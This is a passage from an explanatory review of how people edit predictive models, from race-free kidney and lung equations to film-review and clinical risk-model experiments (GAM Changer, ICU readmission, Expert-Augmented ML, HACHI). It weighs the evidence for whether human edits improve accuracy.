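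Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study of more than 547,000 patients that examined whether switching to the 2021 equation changed what doctors do. The researchers knew of no earlier assessment of this kind. Stanford's switch did not noticeably change how often Black patients were referred to kidney specialists. Doctors consider more than eGFR, so a correct edit can have little effect on care, just as a wrong one can. The transplant list was different because a fixed threshold determined who could wait.

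Most American laboratories have now dropped the race-based eGFR calculation, according to the American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change*, but McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, still describes adoption across health systems as uneven. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations urged hospitals to use race-free eGFR for drug decisions as well, in place of the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which dates from 1976 and never had a race term.

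### Lung function and dialysis ratings

In a lung test, a laboratory measures how much air a person can blow out and compares it with the value predicted for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. The equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 also used race, and predicted lower values for Black people. Suppose a Black man and a White man both blow out 3 liters, and the equations predict 3.4 liters for the Black man and 4 liters for the White man. The Black man is at 88% of his predicted value and the White man is at 75%, so a doctor might look for disease only in the White man.

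Experts often attributed differences in lung size between racial groups to body proportions. But poverty, air pollution and poor childhood nutrition can also reduce lung size, and using a separate standard for each group treats their effects as normal. The Global Lung Function Initiative later produced a single set of equations, GLI Global, which gives each group equal weight. The American Thoracic Society recommended this race-neutral approach in 2023.

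Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated that the new equations would change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having a breathing impairment. Diagnoses of impairment without airway obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. More Black veterans would qualify for disability payments, but a lower lung-function score can disqualify someone from a job such as firefighting.

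Researchers can check a kidney formula against measured GFR. Lung volume is already measured directly, and the dispute is over what counts as normal, so researchers can only check how well each standard predicts illness and death. Diao and colleagues found that the old and new equations predicted these outcomes about equally well. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either, and the choice depends on who should bear the harm of a wrong label. Hospitals have moved slowly, and of eight institutions in one coalition that chose to work on lung tests, five were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

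KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more medical specialties had moved away from race-based tools by November 2026. Some removals happen without a debate among specialists. In July 2025, the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity, which it had used to adjust the death rates of dialysis centers. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) warns that thousands of centers could now appear better or worse even though their care has not changed, and that the new ratings could influence where patients go for treatment.

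## Experiments with people who edit a learned model

Researchers can test how a person's edits affect a small model by scoring it before and after the edits on cases the person never saw. Wu and colleagues did this with 25 people in their film review study. The same comparison isn't possible for the kidney equations, because nobody can rerun their history without the race term.

### Deleting words from a film review model

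The participants were students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves. Each received a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote) trained on 400 reviews. The program ranked the model's words and phrases by how well they separated positive reviews from negative ones, and showed the participant the top 56 words one at a time. Each word appeared with ten short excerpts from reviews and two F1 scores, measured on a development set of 100 reviews with and without the word in the model. The program deleted the word and retrained the model if the participant called it irrelevant, and left the model unchanged if the participant called it relevant.

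F1, defined in the first section, is the harmonic mean of precision P (correctness of the positive labels) and recall R (coverage of the positive reviews):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, a little below the ordinary average of 0.75. If half the reviews are positive, a model that labels every review positive has an F1 of 0.67, so the baseline for scores in this experiment is 0.67 rather than zero.

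The average F1 reported in the first section rose by 0.040 on the development set but fell slightly on the test set of 2,500 reviews. The development set had only 100 reviews, so the rise amounts to roughly four more correct answers.

The published figures for the fall are hard to reconcile. An average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 among 25 people would normally give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.019 to −0.003, but Wu and colleagues report an interval that includes zero and no significant change on a rank test. Either way, the edits did not improve the average model, and they may have made it slightly worse.

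Some participants ended up with better models. The researchers looked for something that distinguished these participants from the others, such as the order of the words or the number they deleted, and found nothing. Even the models that improved had scores that went up and down throughout the session.

### Belief outweighed the scores

The participants deleted 28.3 of the 56 words on average. The development scores favored deleting 25.8 words, and the participants deleted 14.2 of those. Deleting 28.3 words at random would have included about 13 of them, so the participants made very little use of the scores.

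A companion experiment shows what they went by instead. Wu and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 56 words with invented scores. Some of the scores contradicted common sense. For "amazing", the screen showed 52 with the word and 94 without it. The researchers then fitted a formula to the answers:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 × score + 3.464 × strength − 0.621 × score × strength

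Here "score" is the advantage of keeping the word, and "strength" is how positive or negative a dictionary rates the word, both on normalized scales. Strength counted about three times as much as the score, and a favorable score alone usually did not make people keep a neutral word. The 25 people with machine-learning training followed almost the same formula, with weights of 1.099 for score and 3.270 for strength. On a five-point scale of importance, they rated their own knowledge of a word at 4.24 and the score at 1.96.

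They had some reason to distrust the scores. Removing a single word changed the development F1 by more than 0.04 on average, about as much as a whole session of edits did. Most of the change from removing a word was probably noise, because 100 reviews is a small sample and a random forest varies somewhat each time it is trained.

But people's beliefs about a word can mislead too. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) found in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* that "fit" predicts a bad review of a car product. Buyers mention fit when a part did not fit, and seldom praise a part that did. The models learned from 200,000 reviews per product category, so the pattern was not an accident of a small sample.

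The same study tested ways of explaining such words to 300 crowdworkers. People could correctly judge a word's direction from a chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained it, but they did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy. They did best with the chart plus examples or typical phrases. Qu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted words at random and participants invented reasons why those words mattered. So an editor's ability to explain a pattern is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

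### 97,200 simulated sessions

Wu and colleagues also simulated editors, because an experiment with twenty-five people and one model can't show whether its result depends on the setting. Each simulated editor proposed one change after another and stopped after rejecting 1,000 in a row. Some accepted changes based only on the words, some based only on the development score, and some using the formula fitted to the practitioners. They deleted words, replaced words with longer phrases, or worked through the model's worst errors one document at a time.

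The researchers tested every combination of these three ways of judging and three kinds of edits with three collections of text, three amounts of data, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs. Overall, test F1 was not significantly affected by the kind of edit or by whether people judged by belief, scores or a mixture of the two.

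Some conditions did have an average effect:

| Condition | Average change in test F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 examples | Gain (p < 0.001) |
| 1,000 examples | None detected (p = 0.359) |
| 5,000 examples | Loss (p < 0.001) |
| Film reviews | Small gain (p = 0.044) |
| Spam emails | Loss (p = 0.002) |
| Tweets | Loss (p = 0.004) |
| Logistic regression | Loss (p < 0.01) |
| Extreme regularization | Gain (p < 0.001), but the models stayed poor |

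The results for different amounts of data agree with the earlier arithmetic, in which a wrong deletion does less harm, and may even help, when a model has few examples. The edits also mattered less as data grew, with the standard deviation of the change falling from about 0.019 with 500 examples to 0.009 with 5,000.

The human participants edited film review models built from 500 reviews, including the development set. Both the use of film reviews and the amount of data favored the simulated editors, yet the participants' edits didn't improve the models. The simulations therefore don't confirm that people's deletions do harm in that setting, but they do support the weaker conclusion that deleting words seldom improves a well-trained model.

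The simulated beliefs were also cruder than real ones. They came from a general dictionary that treats "Oscar" as neutral, though it is high praise in a film review. The many runs make small effects easier to detect, but they don't make the study broader because they all used the same three collections of text.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The practitioners mostly ignored the model's feedback. People who take it seriously can instead cause the double counting described in the first section.

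Suppose a program estimates how strongly a phrase affects a product's rating. Before it sees any data, it assumes a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The data then give an estimate of 1, also with variance 1. Bayes' rule weights each number by one divided by its variance, so the program gets

mean = (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2, variance = 1/2

The program now shows a person the data's estimate of 1. The person knows nothing about the phrase and repeats it. If the program treats this echo as a new measurement with variance 1, it gets

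mean = (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2/3, variance = 1/3

Nobody has learned anything, but the estimate has moved further toward the data and the program has become more confident. If the data were misleading and the true effect is 0, the error has grown from 0.50 to 0.67. The person has made the error from the data harder to correct without adding any false belief of their own.

Daee and colleagues studied this with 48 university students and researchers, and analyzed the answers of 45. Each participant saw 70 words and phrases from reviews of kitchen products and moved a slider to show how likely each one was to matter for the rating. The slider started at the model's estimate for 22 people and at zero for the other 23. The starting point seems to have influenced the answers. The model gave "heavy" a probability of 0.20, and people who saw this answered 0.36 on average, compared with 0.52 for those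 who did not.

To correct for this, the researchers assumed that people combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule. The program can then calculate what the person added by dividing the odds of their answer by the odds of the estimate. For "buy this", the example in the first section, the odds rose from 2.33 (a probability of 0.70) to 3.35 (0.77), so the person's own knowledge multiplied them by 1.43. Someone who repeats 0.70 multiplies the odds by 1 and so adds nothing.

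Without the correction, a program can move its estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a person sees an estimate of 0.70, thinks it is too high and answers 0.60. A program that treats 0.60 as independent evidence that the phrase matters will raise its estimate to 0.78, while the corrected program will lower it to 0.60.

The advice reduced the model's test error even when taken at face value, and the correction reduced it further. The correction improved the result for all 22 people, and on average it helped more for the 12 who said they had considered the model's estimates. The correlation between that group's answers and the model's estimates was 0.46 before the correction and about zero afterward.

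Echoing may not explain the whole gain. The 23 people who never saw the estimates produced a test error of 1.749, almost the same as the uncorrected 1.744 of those who did. If echoing had greatly increased the error, the people who saw the estimates should have done clearly worse, unless seeing them also helped.

The correction also gives people more influence when they disagree with the model. The model put "recommend" at 0.16, and people who had seen that figure answered 0.74. Combining the two as separate evidence gives 0.35, while the corrected program uses 0.74. Some of the improvement may have come from letting people overrule a model that was wrong about an obvious word. The experiment did not separate this from the effect of removing echoes.

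### Advice that helped

Other experiments found larger benefits from people's knowledge of words. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones asked six graduate students and two company employees which words would help to sort documents by topic. The participants rated their knowledge of the topics at 2.4 out of 5, but they still found 65% of the 20 most predictive words for each topic, and 58% of the words they marked were among those 20. A program trained on 50 labeled documents found only 38% of the top 20, and 35% of the words it chose were among them. The participants took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document.

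The researchers then replayed these answers to a learning program. Whenever a participant had marked a word as relevant, the program multiplied its values by ten, which made the word easier to rely on, and it left the other words in place. F1 improved most when the program had very few labeled documents:

| Topic | 7 documents, no advice | 7 documents, advice | 22 documents, no advice | 22 documents, advice |
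|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

For cars and motorcycles, 15 more documents reduced the advantage from 0.25 to 0.02. For Hurricane Mitch, the advantage hardly shrank because the program still could not recognize the topic without advice.

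*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment with 43 people with no background in machine learning. Each read 24 labeled messages about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space, and had twelve minutes to highlight anything that would help a program recognize the topic. They marked about 32 words and phrases each.

The participants' advice was good but far from ideal. Their chosen words scored an average of 0.035 on a measure of how much each word revealed about the topic, compared with 0.078 for the best words in the collection. Participants preferred words close in meaning to the topic, and none chose "writes", the most useful word for medicine. About 40% of their choices were new to the program, such as "space shuttle" or "for sale" together with a dollar sign, and including these raised F1 slightly.

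Das and colleagues tested three learning methods, and all three did better with this advice than without it. The best was a version of naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in each topic. If someone links "shuttle" to outer space, the program treats the word as if it had occurred a few more times in that topic, and real messages can outweigh this later. With ten ideal words per topic, the method's F1 rose from 0.643 to 0.817. Real people's advice produced smaller gains, and for some methods F1 was about ten points lower than with ideal words.

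In a third approach, explanatory debugging, the program shows which words led to a prediction and the user corrects them. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) found in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* that it increased participants' understanding of the program by 52% and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. The traditional system offered neither explanations nor a way to give advice about words, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. Efficiency is also different from final accuracy. Wu and colleagues point out that the tool had no separate development set, so users could have fitted their corrections to the test data without noticing.

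### Why deletion did worse than advice

The amount of data explains part of the difference. Seven documents give a program almost no evidence about which words matter, so even a moderately informed person can add something new. But Daee and colleagues trained their model on 500 reviews, more than the 400 in the film review experiment, and people still improved it.

How the program used a judgment probably mattered more. In the film review experiment, calling "awful" relevant had no effect because the word was already in the model, and only calling a word irrelevant changed anything. Yet people seem much better at naming words that matter than at ruling out words that don't, as "writes", "fit" and "problems" show. The 56 words had also ranked as the most informative in the training data, so every deletion went against some evidence. The other experiments mainly used people's knowledge of what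 was relevant.

The edits also differed in strength. A deleted word stays out of the model even if many later reviews show that it was useful. When a word is instead given a few imaginary occurrences, or has its values multiplied by ten, its influence still depends on the data. Participants in the advice experiments also saw no running score, so they could not adjust their advice to raise it.

Good advice can still fail if the algorithm is unsuitable. On one collection of news stories, ten ideal words per topic raised the F1 of naive Bayes from 0.665 to 0.776. When Das and colleagues let the program learn from unlabeled stories too, F1 fell to 0.431 with the same advice. The unlabeled stories caused the drop, since F1 was only 0.403 without advice, and the advice made up little of it.

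No experiment with human editors has varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is still a guess. The experiments also used different texts and measures, so their gains are hard to compare directly.

### Rewriting the rules of a model

More recent work lets people edit explanations that cover the whole model. In the main experiment of *Editable XAI*, Chen and colleagues gave 43 university students decision trees for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen students could only read the model's tree, fourteen could write their own, and fourteen could write their own and ask a program called CoExplain to improve it.

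CoExplain converts the student's tree into an equivalent neural network, trains the network on data and converts the result back into a tree. During training it balances three goals: fitting the data, keeping the student's predictions and keeping the shape of the student's tree. The student controls the last two with sliders and can accept all, some or none of the changes.

The researchers deliberately created a conflict between the students and the model. They divided each dataset into two groups of cases with different patterns and trained the model on one group. The students received a guideline rule drawn from the other. Average accuracy depended strongly on which group the researchers used for testing:

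| | Cases like the model's training data | Cases like the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% |

The hand-edited trees were therefore 19 points less accurate than the original model on data like the model's own and 22 points more accurate on the guideline cases. Testing on only one of these groups would make the edits look like either a serious mistake or a great success. If future cases were a mixture, the hand-edited trees would be more accurate overall than the original model when more than about 47% of cases resembled the guideline. For CoExplain, the break-even share is about 26%.

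These results are good evidence that people can transfer a rule they are given into a model, but weaker evidence that they know when a model needs changing, because the researchers supplied a guideline that suited the second group. A student equally confident in a wrong guideline might have lost accuracy on both groups. The advantage on guideline cases is also less certain than it appears from the averages, because the overall difference between the three conditions was not statistically significant there.

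Students also worked faster with CoExplain, taking 3.4 minutes per task compared with 7.2 minutes by hand. For heart disease, Chen and colleagues estimated that matching the edited model by retraining on guideline cases would take 148 labels, or about 16 minutes of labeling. That estimate assumes every label follows the guideline exactly.

The students accepted about 90% of the program's suggestions, which draw on data the editor has not studied and so might catch the editor's mistakes. When CoExplain kept removing age from the house price rules, one student decided to "just follow the AI and see." A pharmacy student accepted a heart rate threshold because the numbers were unfamiliar. If an editor accepts suggestions for such reasons, the edited tree contains little independent human knowledge, and the editor's approval should not count as a second opinion.

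### Confidence and expertise

Editing made the students much better at predicting what the model would do. In the heart disease task, those who had written their own tree predicted its output correctly 89% of the time before looking at the explanation, compared with 61% for those who could only read. This is unsurprising, since they had written the rules and could predict what those rules would output even if the rules were wrong.

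People may also expect a model to improve when it does not. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 180 people, who reviewed a model that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Some participants corrected its labels or named the words it should use, but the researchers never applied this feedback. Participants who gave detailed feedback expected more improvement than others, but even those who gave none generally expected the model to get better. With a model that was right about 76% of the time, being able to give feedback also reduced frustration and increased trust.

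*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) adds a reason for caution about such ratings. It distinguishes between correcting an objective error and moving a model closer to the user's own way of thinking. The user may want the latter when a task has no single right answer, but when there is one, a model can agree more with its editor and become less accurate.

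Most participants in these experiments were students, crowdworkers or people trained in machine learning. This matters little for film and product reviews, because ordinary readers know the subject well, but it matters more for the heart disease task, in which several students asked for help with basic medical values. Professionals might give better advice, but they might also defend a wrong belief more firmly.

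*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) did recruit professionals, asking 74 healthcare experts to improve a model through manual and automated changes to its training data. The manual changes led to higher prediction accuracy. Because the experts edited the data rather than the model's parts, the learning algorithm still set how much weight each pattern received.

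## Clinicians who edit risk models

It is harder to tell whether an edit has helped in medicine than in the film review experiment, where new reviews could settle the question. Clinicians often edit a risk model because they think a hospital's records are misleading, and more records from the same hospital would be misleading in the same way. Most of the models they edit are generalized additive models, which add up one risk curve per feature to get the log-odds of an outcome such as death.

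### Changing one curve

An editor can redraw one curve in an additive model without changing the others. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, and put the overall risk into the model's constant term. Deleting a curve then leaves the average score unchanged.

Predictions for individual patients can still go wrong when two features overlap. Suppose a model predicts death from pneumonia and gives a patient with neither asthma nor wheezing a score of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. In the training data, extra care lowered the score of patients with asthma by 0.8. Most of them also wheezed, so training split the 0.8 into −0.5 for asthma and −0.3 for wheezing. A physician now wants to remove the effect of the extra care. For a patient who has asthma and wheezes, the options look like this:

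| Version of the model | Score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Asthma curve set to zero | −2.2 − 0.3 = −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Asthma deleted and model retrained, so that wheezing moves to −0.6 | −2.2 − 0.6 = −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Both effects removed | −2.2 | 10% |

The first edit flattens the asthma curve, so the repair looks complete, but the wheezing curve still contains part of the effect. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining works even less well, because the wheezing curve then absorbs much of the effect that was in the asthma curve. Retraining without it also lowers the predicted risk from 7.6% to 5.7% for people who wheeze for other reasons and never got the extra care.

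In the earlier arithmetic, it helped that the model could recover useful information from related features after an editor had wrongly deleted it. Here the editor wants the information gone, so it is safer to keep asthma in the model during training, flatten its curve afterward, and then check the curves of related features. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and the editor has to check those too.

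### The asthma pattern

The best-known argument for editing comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which learned readable rules from the records, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

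In the records, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent such patients home without that care.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural network's asthma problem, but they could not see what else it had learned. It might have made a similar mistake about pregnant women, for instance, if those patients had also received unusually intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

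Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so on these data they could have an editable model without losing accuracy. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They proposed setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

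This is a strong case because the editor knows something that no test on similar patients would reveal. In a talk on machine learning in health care, Caruana (2017) argued that a model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it, even if it has an AUC of 0.95 on data from a million patients.

Researchers could check the race terms in kidney formulas against measured GFR, but an editor can't find the right value for asthma in these records. Most people with asthma received intensive care, so the records don't show how often they would die without it. Setting the curve to zero gives them an average risk, which is probably still too low.

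### Treatment effect, data fault or true finding

Asthma also looks protective in newer data, but the reason is less clear. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. All of these patients were critically ill, so faster admission to intensive care probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although people with asthma may have arrived at an earlier stage. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pooled studies of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found 22% lower odds of death with asthma. The difference was clear in patients aged 60 or over but not in younger ones. Better care could explain both results, but so could something about asthma or its treatment. An editor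 who automatically flattens every favorable asthma curve might therefore remove a true finding.

One check is to compare patients who received the same care at the same stage of illness. If the advantage disappears, it was probably a treatment effect. This comparison requires records of what care patients received and when it began, which risk models often leave out.

Data faults are easier to find, because counting the patients along the curve often reveals them. In the pneumonia data, the curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered them as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients. No expert could say what the curve should look like between 40 and 120, because there were no recorded rates there to learn it from.

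A third possibility is that the drop in predicted risk after age 100 was due to chance. The dataset had very few patients over 95, and the error bars were wide enough to fit a constant risk. Retraining on other samples would show whether the drop persists.

The same curve jumped at about age 86, which was harder to explain. Caruana and colleagues thought that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an artifact. An editor should smooth out the jump if it is an artifact, but if doctors give the oldest patients less care, their higher risk is real for as long as that continues, and smoothing would hide it.

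### What physicians changed with GAM Changer

The physicians and researchers who built GAM Changer smoothed out the jump. The tool lets an editor select a stretch of a curve and drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it, or set it to zero. An editor can also make the stretch never fall, or never rise, with the smallest change that achieves this. If four neighboring scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with equal numbers of patients, making them never fall changes them to 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

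Wang and colleagues added several safeguards to the tool. Editors can limit its running accuracy figures to patients in the selected range or to a subgroup such as women. A second panel shows how the affected patients differ from the rest, which can reveal a related feature or an unequal effect. The tool also keeps a history in which editors can explain and reverse each change, and it requires them to review all edits before saving the model.

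Besides the temperature and blood pressure edits described in the first section, the sepsis physician changed the curve for breathing rate. Predicted risk fell when a child's breathing rate was more than 21 breaths a minute below normal for their age. The team knew of no physiological reason for this, so the physician flattened that part of the curve. For fast breathing, the physician made risk rise with the rate but rejected a straight line, which would have erased a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. The physician kept the plateau because children with bronchiolitis or asthma often breathe at these rates without having sepsis.

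The team also edited the pneumonia model from Caruana and colleagues' study. *GAM Changer* (2021) had presented such edits as a hypothetical scenario, but this time a physician took part. The team set the asthma effect to zero, smoothed the curve from age 81 to 87, and raised the predicted risk for people over 100 to that of slightly younger patients.

The last of these edits shows that the main accuracy figure can barely change when an edit introduces errors. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and wrongly moved two survivors into the high-risk group, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. Even the figures for the selected range are weak evidence, because 28 patients are too few to measure a death rate. If the true rate were 20%, a group this size could easily have anywhere from 2 to 10 deaths.

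Wang and colleagues did not test whether the edited models led to better care. They checked both the pneumonia and the sepsis edits only on patients in the training data, and a hospital study of the sepsis model was planned but had not begun. They acknowledge that their safeguards cannot guarantee that users won't overfit a model or build harmful bias into it. One of the seven data scientists who tried the tool similarly worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

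### Inspecting 85 curves in four hours

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a model's performance before and after clinicians edited it. The data came from 15,589 intensive care stays at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it, which happened after 5.7% of stays.

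Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected 85 terms, of which 80 were curves for single features and five were for pairs of features. They agreed beforehand on four reasons for removing a term: it reproduced a health care disparity, it came from an artifact in the data, it contradicted medical knowledge, or nobody could interpret it. The inspection took four hours, about three minutes per term. They found problems in 33 terms and removed 18, including all five pair terms.

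Because so few patients returned, the researchers relied mainly on PR-AUC, which is higher when a model finds more of the rare cases with fewer false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.057.

| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| The 80 curves selected by importance | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The 80 curves plus five pair terms (the inspected model) | 0.113 | 0.646 |
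| After inspection: 67 curves | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The edited model had a higher AUC and PR-AUC than the model the team inspected, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that it generalizes better. But the improvement seems to come from removing the five pair terms. The program had added them after fitting the 80 curves, and they had lowered both scores, so removing them roughly restored the earlier model. The edited model had almost the same AUC as the 80 curves alone and a lower PR-AUC. These differences are also small relative to the scores' standard deviations, which are mostly around 0.02. The physicians also removed 13 single curves, which therefore had no clear effect on accuracy.

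Some of the removals may have been valuable anyway. The team noticed from the patient counts that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting time, and they removed five curves that depended on the old method. Nobody tested the effect of these five removals separately.

The team had less evidence for other decisions. They noticed that they tended to explain curves without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they tended to trust that the program had found something real. They kept 15 terms despite finding problems with them, because most curves had some flaw and they removed only terms whose flaws seemed to matter for many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would often decide differently.

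### Using disagreement to find faults

A group of clinicians can also judge a model's patterns without seeing the outcome data. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 24,508 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital and extracted 126 rules, each describing a group of patients. One group might be people under 74 with a low coma score. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of death relative to all patients, on a five-point scale, without seeing how many had died. They took 41 minutes on average.

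The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and again by the actual death rates. The clinicians agreed with the data in most cases. The largest disagreements exposed faults on both sides:

| Group of patients | Clinicians' estimate compared with the records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low coma score | Higher | The records gave patients on breathing tubes the lowest score because staff could not assess them |
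| High blood oxygen for the oxygen supplied | Lower | The measurement was missing for most patients without a breathing tube |
| Over 80 but otherwise stable | Higher | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | Lower | Clinicians underestimated these warning signs |

The oxygen ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. A rule for ratios above about 337 therefore excluded all of these patients and mostly picked out people on breathing tubes. Above that cutoff, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The clinicians were right that a high ratio is a good sign, but in this model high ratios served as a sign of a breathing tube.

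The coma score problem extends beyond this dataset. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) notes that when staff cannot assess a patient, they sometimes enter the lowest score and sometimes the highest, and that the practice may differ between units. The evidence about age is less certain. Doctors may admit only the fitter patients over 80 to intensive care, in which case the clinicians would be wrong about this group but right about old age in general.

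Gennatas and colleagues then removed the rules with the most disagreement and tested the model on three sets of patients. Removing rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from the original data. It improved predictions on the same hospital's records, which a database team had recoded, and on new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made predictions worse again. With the better rules, the model also needed only about 400 training patients, instead of 800, to reach its best performance on the recoded data.

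This is some of the best evidence that clinicians' judgment can improve a model, because the gain appeared on data the model had not learned from. But the recoded records were a favorable test for the clinicians' edits, because rules that depended on faults in the old coding were bound to fail there. The later patients came from the same hospital, so the benefit at other hospitals is unknown.

Removing rules because clinicians disagree with them also doesn't distinguish faults in the data from the clinicians' own mistakes. It discards both a misleading rule about coma scores and a possibly correct rule about patients over 80. The researchers could tell the two apart only by investigating, which included asking the database team how it had coded the scores. Once they knew about the breathing tubes, adding that information to the model would have been better than removing the rule.

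A gentler version of the method keeps every rule but makes it costly for the model to rely on disputed ones. One form of the penalty on a rule with weight c is

penalty = λ × (D / s) × |c|

where D is the size of the disagreement between the clinicians and the data, s is how much the clinicians differ among themselves, and λ is how far to trust them. If D is 40, the penalty factor is 40λ when s is 1 and 20λ when s is 2, so a divided group has less influence. Gennatas and colleagues point out a trap in choosing λ. With enough validation data from the same source as the training data, the best λ will be zero, which means ignoring the clinicians entirely. The validation data have to come from somewhere else, ideally another hospital.

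Reviewing rules learned from data may also suit experts better than writing rules from scratch. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, asked an expert for conditions that should predict unplanned hospital or clinic visits. The expert's rules caught none of the 54 visits in data from 214 patients. Learned rules caught 19% of visits, but only 5% of their alarms were correct. Two cancer specialists understood the learned rules and suggested changes, though Trojan and colleagues say only that these changes could potentially improve the rules.

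### Revising the concepts an AI agent proposes

In a newer approach, an AI agent finds the features and clinicians revise its instructions. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HACHI. A language model reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The agent answers each question for every patient, fits a simple weighted model, and keeps a new question if it improves the predictions. A team of clinicians and data scientists then reviews the result for an hour or two and starts another round. The team's changes apply to every patient, unlike concept corrections.

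The team tried HACHI on two tasks at the University of California, San Francisco. The first used five questions to identify traumatic brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a head injury. The second used ten questions to predict kidney injury after general surgery.

| AUC | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain injury | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
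| Kidney injury, 2016 to March 2024 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.73 | – |
| Kidney injury, April to December 2024 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.76 | – |

In the brain injury task, the first model's AUC was misleadingly high. One of its questions was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn about from the very scan the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. The team found that many children had already been diagnosed at other hospitals, and removed them from the data. Another question was whether the note mentioned a coma score at all, which reflected how staff wrote notes. These repairs lowered the AUC but made the model more useful.

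In the third round, a data scientist's suggestion led the agent to accept a question only if its weight had the expected sign. The language model, not a clinician, supplied the expected signs, so a false belief could also have come from the language model. The team then noticed that the risk model worked much better at the Oakland campus (0.93) than at Mission Bay (0.71), which had contributed fewer patients. Giving the campuses equal weight in round 4 coincided with a rise to 0.80 at Mission Bay and no drop at Oakland.

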